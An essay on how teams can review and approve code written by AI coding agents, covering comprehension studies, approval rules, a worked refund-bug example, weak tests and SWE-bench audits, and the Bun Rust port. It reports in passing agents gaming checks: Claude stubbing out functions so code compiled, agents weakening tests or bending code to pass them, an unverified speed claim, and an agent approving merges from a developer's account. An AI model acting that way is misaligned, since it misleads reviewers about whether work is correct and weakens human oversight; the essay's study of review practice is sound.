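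A person who directs a coding agent usually handles the code less than these participants did. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied a closer case, in which 54 computer science students built a small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code. They could not look at the code while answering, except for snippets included in some questions.

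The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements than the chatbot users, but they knew less about their own programs. When shown two snippets that did the same thing, they picked the one from their program 59.3% of the time, compared with 96% for chatbot users and 50% for guessing. This mostly tests memory, and an approver doesn't need to recognise code by its style. The questions about what a piece of code was for are more relevant, and agent users scored 63% on those, compared with 86% for chatbot users.

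There was no difference on questions about what would happen if somebody changed a line (74.1% against 75%). An approver might ask this kind of question about moving the key into the loop, so the result is somewhat reassuring. But the students could see the relevant snippet, and a typical question was what would happen if the name of a page element no longer matched the name the program looked for. Anyone who knows web programming can answer that without knowing the rest of the program. Balepur and colleagues themselves suggest that these questions may have been too easy.

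The students also spent 20 minutes extending their small games, with only the limited chatbot to help them. The agent users did about as well as the others, which is relevant to worries about later repairs. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent users' weaker understanding of their code cancelled out the advantage of starting with a more complete version. That explanation is tentative because the study had only 54 students.

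A requester needs to know the tools that code uses before she can repair it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this kind of knowledge in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 developers two tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and let half of them use a chat assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15%, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for that group and 67% for the other. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

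The gap was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Five participants in the mutation experiment also said their own mistakes had taught them where to look. Someone who requests code from a capable agent has fewer such mistakes to learn from.

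Not every experiment found a loss of comprehension, and Oertel and colleagues cite two that did not. Alakmeh and colleagues compared work with and without AI among 21 participants and found no major difference in comprehension, although developers who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it and struggled to apply what they had done to other work. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a gap as large as the one between self-written and generated code. In the other experiment, by Qiao and colleagues, 15 people changed an existing codebase with GitHub's Copilot. They performed better with it but understood the codebase no better.

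A requester who has worked through the code with a model therefore seems to be a fair, though imperfect, substitute for the author in small programs. None of these experiments tested a requester who types one sentence and submits whatever comes back. She has read only her own request, so she is in much the same position as the people who had seen only the task description.

### What two readers would miss

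The mutation experiment gives a rough idea of what a team loses with the author. Suppose that an author and an unfamiliar approver both search a change for faults, and that whether one of them misses a fault has nothing to do with whether the other does. The share that gets past both is then the product of their separate misses. An author misses 11.5% and the approver 33.1%:

0.115 × 0.331 = 0.038, or 3.8%

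If a requester who produced the code with a model takes the author's place, she misses 20%:

0.20 × 0.331 = 0.066, or 6.6%

On these figures, if only the approver reads the code, 33.1% of faults get through, nearly nine times as many as when the author reads it too. Replacing the author with an attentive requester lets through fewer than twice as many faults as with the author. Even a requester unfamiliar with the agent's code would be worth having as a reader, because two unfamiliar readers would together miss 11%.

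The assumption that the author and approver miss faults independently is generous, because some faults are hard for everybody. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the faults are easy and half are hard, that the author misses 3% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, and that the approver misses 10% and 56.2%. Their overall miss rates are still 11.5% and 33.1%, but together they now miss 5.8%, because the hard faults tend to get past both. In the worst case, the approver misses everything the author misses and so adds nothing.

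There are two other reasons to treat the results as an illustration. Every task was a single method, so no fault could be in a configuration file, where the shop's 20-second limit is set. Participants also knew there were faults to find. An approver usually doesn't know this, so he may read less closely and miss more.

Participants chatted with a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, which is small enough for the researchers to run themselves. The researchers tried the grading task on the model ten times beforehand, and its first attempt failed every time, so participants given that task had to work on the answer and probably learned something by doing so. A stronger agent might get the answer right immediately and leave the requester knowing less. But Oertel and colleagues point out that it might also write code closer to what the requester expected, which would make the code easier to understand.

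The calculation probably also overstates how well authors find faults in their code. The experimenter planted the faults after the author had finished, so none came from the author's misunderstandings. A developer who wrongly believes that a timeout means the card was not charged will write a retry without a key and see nothing wrong when she rereads it. The person who requested code from an agent may not share the mistake that produced the fault. The comparison between author and requester is therefore less certain than the point that a second careful reader helps.

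### Keeping somebody who can answer

The quickest way to replace the author is to have the requester read the change first and answer the approver's questions about it. In the mutation experiment, participants averaged 14 minutes 31 seconds to produce a solution with the model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. They could have spent another four minutes reading the code, the time a stranger took to search it, and still have finished six minutes sooner than without the model. This calculation may not hold for a change that touches twenty files, but the approver would have to read the same files with even less context than the requester.

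How the requester reads the changes also matters. Among the agent users Balepur and colleagues studied, the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7% on the questions. The six who accepted changes automatically by typing their next prompt averaged 61.5%. The groups are tiny, and the file-by-file group already knew more web programming. Even that group scored below the average of the students who had written their own code. The approver can find out what a requester has understood by asking about something the description leaves out, such as what happens when the payment company declines a card. If the requester has to ask the agent before answering, nobody knows the change yet.

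A second person should then approve. Where a repository requires approvals, GitHub ensures this for its own agent by not counting the requester's approval. But the rule doesn't make the requester read the code, and if she hasn't, the team has the 33.1% arrangement with one more person listed. The second reviewer may also be Copilot rather than a person, if administrators let its approval count.

Agents that work through a developer's own account weaken such rules further. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes this at Bashi AI, a London startup where he is the technical lead. The company required an approval from an account other than the author's. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 non-bot merges into the main branch had one. In 71 of them, the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agent,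 but he kept no record of which. Such a rule guarantees approval from a second account, so the team has to make sure separately that a second person is behind it.

A team can also keep the agent's records. Osmani suggests attaching the agent's intentions and rejected options to the pull request, which would preserve some of what an author remembers. If the agent had considered and rejected one key per order, the next person to work on double charges would want to know. At Bashi AI, every session began with a written brief and ended with a written hand-off, which is a sensible minimum. Someone has to save the full record deliberately, because Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. When Manji studied twelve weeks of merges, he had transcripts for only about the last month.

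He also had 2,172 session files with activity in that month, all from his own machine. Nobody will read those to approve a seven-line change. They are useful for looking up answers to specific questions, but a short note of the decisions will help an approver more. The second compiler group had full documentation and still missed the point of the design, and the students with the agent had summaries of everything it had done. A record will help someone who is trying to understand the code, but the team still needs such a person.

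Finally, the approver or the requester can question the agent. The experimental evidence is thin and mixed. Two of the developers Shen and Tamkin observed had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86% on the quiz. Four others who repeatedly had it fix or check their code averaged 24%. This suggests that it matters whether people ask to understand the code or to get it working. But in the web game experiment, the six students who asked for explanations averaged 63.5%, the lowest of the four prompting styles the researchers compared, though they may have asked because they were confused.

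An agent's answers are most useful when the approver can check them against the code. If he asks whether the function retries after a declined card, he can read the loop to check the answer. Questions about reasons are riskier, because an agent in a new session can't remember why the key is above the loop. It infers a likely reason from the code, and the approver can't tell from the answer whether that was the original reason. Its answers about knock-on effects depend on what it has looked at. It could find the web server's 20-second limit if somebody asked whether anything stops waiting before the third try ends, but an approver who doesn't know about the limit is unlikely to ask. A colleague who once spent a morning on that error page might mention it unprompted.

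## Checking that the approver understands the change

A programmer working without AI who doesn't understand a piece of code soon finds out, because the attempt to change it fails. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, calls this a control gate built into ordinary programming. An approver has no similar gate. The agent has already made the change and the required check has passed, so the approver can approve the code without understanding it, and has to test himself to find out whether he does.

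An approver can check that they understand a change in six steps: state what it should do, trace two cases through it, predict a result and run it, name what else it could break, explain why the code takes this approach, and ask or block the merge where they have no answer. The tutorial site Real Python recommends a similar order for AI-generated code, in which reviewers start from the code's intent, run automated checks, read the trickiest parts first, and confirm each problem by running the code before they fix it. This advice comes from practitioners, and the evidence for it is indirect.

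### Six steps through a small refund

Suppose the online shop pays refunds as store credit, and support staff can only refund a whole order. The requester asks the agent to let staff refund part of an order. The agent opens a pull request with the description "Adds partial refunds. Refunds cannot exceed the order total."

Before he opens the diff, the approver writes down what the change should do. If he reads the code first, he is likely to describe what it does and mistake that for what it should do. From the request alone, he might write:

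- Refunding $30 of a $100 order adds $30 to the customer's credit.
- Staff can refund more of the same order later.
- All the refunds on an order together never exceed what the customer paid.

The request didn't mention the last point, but anyone who runs a shop would expect it. Then he opens the diff:

```diff
-def refund(order):
-    order.customer.credit += order.total
-    order.status = "refunded"
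+def refund(order, amount):
+    if amount > order.total:
+        raise ValueError("refund exceeds order total")
+    order.customer.credit += amount
+    order.refunded += amount
+    if order.refunded == order.total:
+        order.status = "refunded"
```

Every order already has a `refunded` figure that starts at zero, and `+=` adds to it. The staff page hides the refund button once an order's status is "refunded".

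Next he traces one normal case and one critical case, line by line, with real numbers. The code handles the normal case correctly. He refunds $30 of a $100 order, the first check allows it, the customer gets $30 of credit, and `refunded` becomes 30. A later $70 refund brings `refunded` to 100, the status changes, and the button disappears.

A critical case is one where a mistake would do harm. The obvious one here is a second refund that is too large, so he refunds $60 and then another $60. The first refund goes through and sets `refunded` to 60. On the second, the code checks whether 60 is more than 100. It isn't, so the refund goes through, and the customer now has $120 of credit for a $100 order. Since 120 does not equal 100, the status never changes, the button stays, and staff can keep refunding.

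The code compares each refund with the order total when it should compare it with the amount not yet refunded. Changing the condition to `order.refunded + amount > order.total` would fix the bug. It is easy to miss because the faulty line looks like the rule the approver has in mind, and the description restates that line in words that are true of any single refund.

An approver who traces code in his head can see what he expects to see, so he should also write down the result he predicts for the critical case, then run that case on a test copy of the shop. If he misread the check and predicted that the second refund would fail, he will see his mistake when the test credits $120. If he traced it correctly, he can report the fault with an example. Without a prediction, he would be testing only the program, not his understanding of it, and might not notice anything odd about a $120 credit.

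Then he names what could break elsewhere. The function now needs an amount, so any code that calls it without one will crash. Suppose a nightly job cancels unsent orders and refunds them. Searching for the function's name would find that job, but not the monthly sales report, which never calls the function. The report leaves out orders whose status is "refunded", so it will now count a $100 order with $90 refunded as a full sale. To catch this, the approver has to ask what else in the shop relies on every order being either fully refunded or not refunded at all.

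He should also be able to say why the code takes this approach. The agent kept one running refund total for each order instead of recording each refund separately. A total is simpler, but if a customer disputes a refund, nobody can tell from the order who gave it or when. Either choice could be right for this shop, and he can't tell which by tracing the code. He needs either the requester's reason or a decision from somebody now.

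If an answer is missing, the approver asks for it and does not approve the change until he has it. "We didn't consider it, and a total is enough for us" counts as an answer to the question about the running total. The overpayment is a fault, so he should block the change until someone fixes it.

A requester can remove some of these questions before anyone else sees the change. When a model proposes a fix that the programmer ezyang (2025) can't easily follow, ezyang has it try another approach until the diff is "obviously correct". The reasoning is that generating another version takes very little effort, so reviewers can expect more of the person who submits the code. It's a good habit, but the refund check also looks obviously correct, so the requester still has to trace code that looks clear.

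With this procedure, the approver will only find faults in the cases he thinks of. None of his three expectations covers a negative amount, for example, and a refund of −$20 would pass the check and take $20 from the customer. This is one more reason to want a second reader who thinks of different cases.

### How far people can judge their own understanding

These checks would be unnecessary if approvers could reliably judge their own understanding of a change. The mutation experiment by Oertel and colleagues also tested how reliable such judgements are. Participants rated their understanding of each solution from 1 to 5 before they knew they would be searching for faults. Of the 33 participants with usable ratings, 18 gave their own code and the generated code the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher, and 3 rated the generated code higher.

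These people took longer as a group to find faults in generated code, so some of the 18 probably overlooked a real difference. Others may have understood both solutions equally well because the tasks were small.

In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point in the ratings was associated with 19.6% less time per mutation, with a plausible range of about 1% to 35%. How well people said they understood the task description did not predict their speed. An approver who is sure of a change's purpose therefore shouldn't assume they know how the code works.

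The ratings would be nearly useless for deciding who may approve a change, though. Seventeen of the 33 participants gave their understanding of the generated code the top mark and another ten gave it a 4, yet participants missed a fifth of the mutations in that code. If a team added a box saying "I understand this change", most of these participants would presumably tick it. A low rating is more useful, because someone who gives themselves a 3 has good reason not to approve yet.

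The participants had also produced the code they were rating, but approvers usually review unfamiliar code. The experiment therefore can't show whether people judge themselves more or less accurately when they haven't produced the code.

In interviews afterwards, all the participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. The researchers had already told them what the study was about, which may have encouraged that answer. But people can know that they tend to understand generated code less well without noticing it in a particular piece of code, and about half the participants hadn't reported it in theirs.

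### What reviewers say they do, and what an experiment found

Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues asked their 239 practitioners what they typically do when one part of a change is probably all right but they can't verify it in the time they have:

| Typical response | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
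| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The rest said that it varied. The rise in asking another reviewer could be due to chance, but the other differences are too large for that. More than half of these practitioners also rely mainly on reasoning through the critical cases themselves when they approve AI-written changes. If they do what they say, it is already common for approvers to trace a critical case and to block a change when an answer is missing.

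Some of their other answers make this less clear. Fewer said they work through difficult logic in their heads when an AI wrote it (46.2%, against 56.4% for human-written code). More said they run or inspect the tests (65.0% against 52.1%) and that they rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5% against 11.1%). Perhaps they reason by trying things out. Rewriting a few lines is a demanding check on understanding, because a reviewer can't rewrite the refund condition without deciding what it should compare. But only about a fifth of reviewers said they do this for AI-written code, and about half of the respondents gave the same reason for approving both kinds of change.

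The questionnaire recorded people's stated habits rather than observed ones. It also put the human and AI versions of each question on the same page, always with the human version first, which invites people to contrast the two.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey with a similar weakness, asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without requesting further explanation, changes that had passed the automated checks. For every type of change, respondents who were less willing to accept AI-written changes outnumbered those who were less willing to accept human-written ones, by 81 to 39 for added tests and 146 to 21 for refactors, which reorganise code without altering its behaviour. The AI question always came second and asked about additional explanation from a human, so AI authorship alone may account for less of the gap than these numbers suggest. The survey found no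 evidence that the gap varied with experience of code review.

An experiment gives reason to doubt that this caution affects the decision. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision, a small edit of the kind that GitHub reviewers can accept with one click. They varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. They counted how often people accepted wrong revisions and rejected correct ones.

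The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but complexity did. People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, and there was no statistically supported evidence that this depended on the label.

The survey and experimental results can both be correct. Singh and colleagues changed only a label on a small edit, while the survey respondents were thinking of whole pull requests, often with no author they could question. The experiment also didn't find a supported effect, but there could still be a small one. Even so, an approver's general suspicion of AI may not protect him, because it may not change what he does with a particular edit.

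The result about complexity matters more for the procedure. People who found the code hard were more willing to accept a change to it, as Singh and colleagues had expected. They reasoned that complex code adds mental load and uncertainty, which makes people rely on whatever suggestion is available. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. It also exposes a weakness in the rule of blocking when in doubt, which works only if the approver notices his doubt and acts on it. If he loses track of the values while tracing a case, he should treat that as a missing answer and ask for a simpler version, rather than assume the code is too sophisticated for him to follow.

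### Making people prove it before a merge

If approvers can't reliably tell whether they understand a change, a team could require proof that they do. The usual proposals are a written explanation, a quiz and a limit on the size of changes.

A written explanation in the approver's own words is the easiest check to introduce. Among the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 33.9% chose something similar, an explicit statement of ownership such as "I can explain and maintain this change", as one of the most useful things to receive with an AI-written change. Only 16.3% chose it for human-written changes. DX's *What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review?*, a newsletter's summary of research, lists a change's description and size as key to how easily people can review it. This is some evidence that a good explanation helps its reader, but not that writing one shows the writer has understood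 the change or leads him to find more faults.

There is still a good argument for asking approvers to describe a change in their own words. To write "staff can never refund more than the customer paid", an approver has to look for the code that ensures this, and in the refund change that code is missing. But an approver could instead write "The function checks the amount, adds it to the customer's credit and updates the order", which is accurate but misses the fault. A team would learn more by asking the approver to describe a case that could go wrong and what the code does in that case.

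An AI-written explanation is much weaker evidence that the approver understands the change. If he pastes one into the form, the team learns nothing about him. Reading one to prepare may not help him either, because agreeing with a clear sentence takes much less work than checking whether it is true. For example, the agent wrote "Refunds cannot exceed the order total" in its description of the refund change. An approver who accepts that sentence will probably read the faulty line as confirmation. The explanation has the same gap as the code, since an agent that didn't account for second refunds will not mention them.

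Some reviewers have noticed that explanations can mislead. One respondent to Rahman and colleagues' survey wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Of the 158 respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 15.8% complained of weak or misleading tests, descriptions and explanations. A few of those surveyed said explanations had left them less certain. These are complaints, so they don't show how often explanations mislead.

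An AI-written explanation can still help if the approver treats it as a list of claims to check. He could find the fault by checking whether the sentence about the order total holds for two refunds.

After an agent has changed his code, the programmer Geoffrey Litt has it write a short quiz to test whether he understands the changes. Others have built tools that use quizzes to control whether code can be merged or deployed. In *GitHub Action PR Quiz Uses AI to Test Understanding of Pull Requests*, dkamm presents a tool that questions reviewers about their agent's code and can block them from deploying code they don't understand. Teams can set how many attempts people get and how small a change must be to skip the quiz. Another tool, Commit Comprehension Gate, sends the diff to Claude and gives developers multiple-choice questions before it allows a merge. Its maker argues in *I built a merge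 gate that quizzes developers on their own code* that automated checks can catch poor style and broken features but can't detect whether a developer understood the change.

The best evidence about such questions comes from *More Code, Less Understanding?*, an experiment by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues that used them to measure understanding. The 69 participants, who were students, researchers and professional developers, each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they wanted and one with none. After each task, OpenAI's o1 model wrote technical questions about the code the participant had just produced, and the participant answered in writing. The median score was 100% for code written without AI and 87.5% for code written with it. Median task completion was more than twice as high with AI.

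AI-written questions can therefore detect that people know less about their AI-assisted code. But the high scores make it harder to use such questions as a gate, because at least half of the participants would have reached a pass mark of 80% on that code. The experiment also did not test whether answering the questions taught participants anything or stopped a faulty change.

Multiple-choice questions are easier still. On a quiz of three questions with four options each, an approver might know enough about programming to rule out two wrong options every time and guess between the other two. His chance of passing by answering all three correctly is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. If he can try three times with fresh questions, it rises to 1 − (7/8)³, or about 33%.

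The bigger difficulty is that the model writing the questions may miss the fault too. Given only the refund diff, it might write, "What happens if staff try to refund more than the order total?" The approver chooses the expected answer, that the function raises an error, and merges the fault with more confidence than before. A better question would be, "An order came to $100 and staff have refunded $60. They refund another $60. How much credit does the customer have?" Hardly anyone could answer "$120" without seeing that something was wrong. But a model can write this question only if it identifies the case, and it can't write one about the sales report unless it has read code outside the diff. A quiz is therefore most useful after the approver has chosen and traced his own cases, when it may raise one he missed.

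Limits on change size rest on a different idea, that a change can be too large for anyone to trace cases through it. Of those Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 57.7% said that the size of an AI-written change affects how far they trust it at first, against 45.0% for human-written changes. Among those who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 26.6% mentioned their scope or volume. Seven of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed said they ask a model for smaller pieces of code because they understand generated code less well. These findings support keeping changes small but give little guidance on where to set a limit. LLVM's maintainers abandoned a limit of 150 lines partly because the number was arbitrary.

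A limit also lets through changes that are short but easy to get wrong. The refund change adds seven lines and would pass any limit a team is likely to set. Splitting it further could do harm. If the repair to the nightly job went into a second pull request, the job would crash every night until somebody merged that one too.

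## Judging what passing tests show

An approver who traces two refunds by hand has checked the code once. If he writes those cases as tests, a computer can repeat the check in a fraction of a second whenever anyone changes the code, so good tests might replace much of the understanding he would otherwise need.

There is a strong case that passing tests could take the place of understanding the code. Tests run the code, so they show what it does. They are as thorough on the ten-thousandth run as on the first, and anyone who doubts the result can run them again. Readers get tired and are less dependable. In the mutation experiment, people searching unfamiliar code missed a third of the faults. Monperrus argues that human reviewers catch surface problems but are unreliable on deep logical ones, and cites a study of Microsoft by Czerwonka and colleagues in support. He adds that an agent can write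 hundreds of lines of plausible code with subtle errors that nobody will see without running the full test suite or exhaustively tracing data through the program.

A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result on the inputs someone chose to try. It doesn't show that the expected result was right, that the code works on other inputs, or that it does well on anything the test doesn't measure, such as speed.

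### Two passing tests and a wrong shipping charge

Suppose the online shop decides that orders of $50 or more ship free and all other orders pay $5. The agent writes this function and two tests for it:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_small_order_pays():
    assert shipping(20) == 5

def test_large_order_ships_free():
    assert shipping(80) == 0
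```

Both tests pass. Teams often judge tests by their coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. These tests run every line and both branches of the `if`, so coverage is 100%. But a customer who spends exactly $50 pays $5 for shipping, because the agent wrote "greater than 50" instead of "50 or more".

The tests rule out very little. If prices are in whole dollars, both tests would pass with free shipping starting at any of the 60 amounts from $21 to $80, and the shop wants only one of them.

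If somebody changes `>` to `>=` and runs the tests again, both tests still pass. Programmers say that this mutation survives, meaning that no test depends on the difference. Here the mutated version is correct and the agent's code is wrong, which somebody who knows the shop's rule can tell but a mutation tool can't.

Suppose the agent notices that nothing tests an order of exactly $50. It has misread the rule, so it adds `assert shipping(50) == 5`. All three tests pass, and the mutation no longer survives. The tests have improved by either measure, but they now require the wrong result. If a colleague later corrects the function, the new test will fail, and she may conclude that her correction was wrong.

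The approver could still have caught this without reading the function. One line of the new test asserts that a $50 order is charged for shipping, and anyone who knows the rule can see that this is wrong. An approver short of time may learn more from reading the tests than from seeing that they passed.

### What agents' tests check

Some tests run code without checking the result. A test that calls `shipping(50)` and ignores the answer will pass unless the function crashes. The part of a test that decides whether a result is right is called its oracle. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, and found weak or no explicit oracles in 80.2% of the changes. Pull requests with strong oracles were somewhat more likely to be merged, after adjusting for factors such as pull request size and agent.

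The 80.2% is alarming but hard to interpret. Banik sorted the changes by their syntax, so a change that only adjusts a test's set-up may count as weak even if the rest of the file checks results carefully. His figure also covers only agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compared agents' pull requests with people's, found that the tests agents add resemble those developers write in the same project. It detected no difference in how well the new tests cover the code they accompany. The developers on these projects may therefore write weak tests too.

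The main difference *Testing with Coding Agents* found is that agent-supported work is less likely to update or remove older tests. If the shop later raises its free-shipping limit to $75, the tests at $20 and $80 will keep passing, though neither tests an order at the new limit. The paper recommends explicitly asking agents to review the tests linked to the code they change. It also suggests two quick checks for reviewers: whether a test modified by an agent still contains an assertion, and, when a pull request only adds tests, which part of the code those tests exercise.

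Agents also run tests while they work, and often treat a pass as a sign that they have finished. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, when the agent's own testing first passed, and compared the result with tests hidden from the agent. In about half the runs, the agent had chosen the test file or module where the hidden tests belonged, yet 28% of those patches failed the hidden tests. When it had run other tests from the project, or only its own script, 40% failed. So "all tests pass" in a pull request description is better evidence if the tests are named, but it is still weak evidence from a model of this size. A stronger model might do better.

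### Patches that passed and were still wrong

Much of the evidence about test-passing code comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before a person fixed it. The agent's patch passes if it satisfies tests that the agent cannot see, mostly ones that came with the human fix. This is harder to pass than most required checks, because the agent can't edit the tests or write code to suit them. Researchers have since judged passing patches by stricter standards.

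The least demanding of these standards is passing the rest of the project's own tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the human fix had changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all the developers' tests on patches from three tools, and an average of 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark broke something that used to work. A team can catch such patches by making the required check run every test.

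Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to strengthen existing tests. The model first writes tests for the parts of the code that a fix affects. It then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and more tests that those patches fail. The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 (19.8%) failed the strengthened ones.

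One of their problems concerns a database password that Django, a tool for building websites, has to give to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches that didn't convert other kinds of value to text passed. Those patches failed a test that used a number as the password.

Yu and colleagues also read 100 of the rejected patches. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Only seven had a boundary or off-by-one error like the one in the shipping function, so a team that tested every boundary and nothing else would miss most of these agents' mistakes.

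People familiar with the projects set an even stricter standard. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and decided whether they would merge them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did not tell them who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years before.

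The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes. METR treated that rate as the most any author could expect, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, maintainers would still not merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, which tests of behaviour don't measure. Others did not solve the problem or broke other code.

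The study is evidence that maintainers look for problems these tests miss, and that some of those problems are plain faults. It does not show that half of test-passing code is faulty. The maintainers turned down nearly a third of the code that their own projects had accepted, so a refusal is partly a matter of taste. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could respond to comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a year old, and METR found that the latest improvements among Anthropic's models were mostly in code quality. METR also says that better prompting might solve many of the problems.

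These results also weaken part of Monperrus's argument for dropping mandatory human review. He points out that the best agents resolve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but a task counts as resolved when the patch passes the tests. No reader judged the patches, so the figure can't show how much a reader would have added.

Tests usually don't check speed, so most pass on slow code as well as fast code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 changes in which agents claimed to make software faster, and found that only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark. They then re-ran 30 merged changes that had altered a test. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs its tests didn't try, so approvers who thought they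 were accepting a speed-up had also accepted different behaviour.

Even a performance test may not check much. Qi and colleagues describe a change in which the agent Devin reported cutting a calculation's running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a test requiring it to finish within 2 seconds. A maintainer suggested 1 second. The team merged the change about an hour after it opened, and nobody reported measuring the speed again. With a 1-second limit, the function could take ten times as long and still pass the test.

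### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the 138 problems.

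In 35.5% of the problems, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. In one, they import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things that nobody asked for. In one such case, the human fix corrected three separate faults, but the description given to the agent mentions only one.

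OpenAI chose problems that its model kept failing, so bad tests were bound to be common among them. About 82 of them were flawed, which is 16% of the full 500. METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, using a small and less selective sample, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 problems. Still, 16% is high for a set that OpenAI had already paid engineers to clean up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

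OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Yu and colleagues also found that the new tests they generated for 53 of the 500 problems were tied to details of the human fix, and had to correct them. Even without those 53 problems, their strengthened tests reject 1,683 patches.

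OpenAI attributes the strictness partly to developers having written the tests to check one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. Most tests in most projects are written this way. When an agent's change fails a required check, the agent may therefore get it to pass by changing correct code to fit a bad test, or by weakening a good test to accept bad code. To tell which happened, the approver has to know what the program should do.

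### A million lines that nobody read in full

The case for relying on tests is strongest when an existing program already defines the right behaviour. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, was such a case. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in Zig, a language in which the programmer must specify when to release memory. Many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from releasing memory too early, twice or not at all. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many programs that contain these mistakes.

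In May 2026 Sumner moved Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The change added just over a million lines, an average of about 3,800 an hour around the clock, which is faster than any approver could read.

He relied mainly on the tests, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks on one Linux system. They were written in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, so they could run against either version of Bun. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor because it let the tests act as a conformance suite, a set of checks that any version of a program must satisfy.

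Before the translation began, Sumner spent three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and had it record how long each piece of memory must last. He read both resulting documents and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file. Two others saw only the resulting change, not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume the change was wrong and find out why. Another copy made the corrections.

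Not every check worked as Sumner intended. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which do compile, so he had to rewrite the instructions. Later, when the whole test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, he confirmed by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped. He also tried various commands himself before merging, and he treated the merge as a commitment to the new version, not as a release.

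Sumner also says he compared much of the old and new code side by side and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. The translation kept the structure of the original, so in his view anyone who understands the Zig code understands the Rust. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program. Sumner could explain how Bun and the translation worked but had not read every line he merged, so his approach was neither vibe coding nor an application of the explanation rule.

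By July the team had fixed all 19 faults it knew the port had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build, while Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and the code inside it out of the builds that users receive. The port had put a necessary step inside a `debug_assert!`, so reloading a page worked in developers' builds but sometimes failed in released ones. A reader comparing the two lines could easily have missed the difference.

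A reader might have quickly caught another fault that more than a million checks missed. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the port set the size of the list's blocks to 64, where the original had used 2,048. This cut the number of names the list could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects ran out. The comment above the line that set the size described 64 as a stand-in until a later phase.

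One test was also wrong for the new Rust version. It gave Bun 25,000 nested tables and passed only if Bun returned an error, as the old version did because it ran out of memory. The Rust version used less memory for this work and read the tables correctly, so it failed the test.

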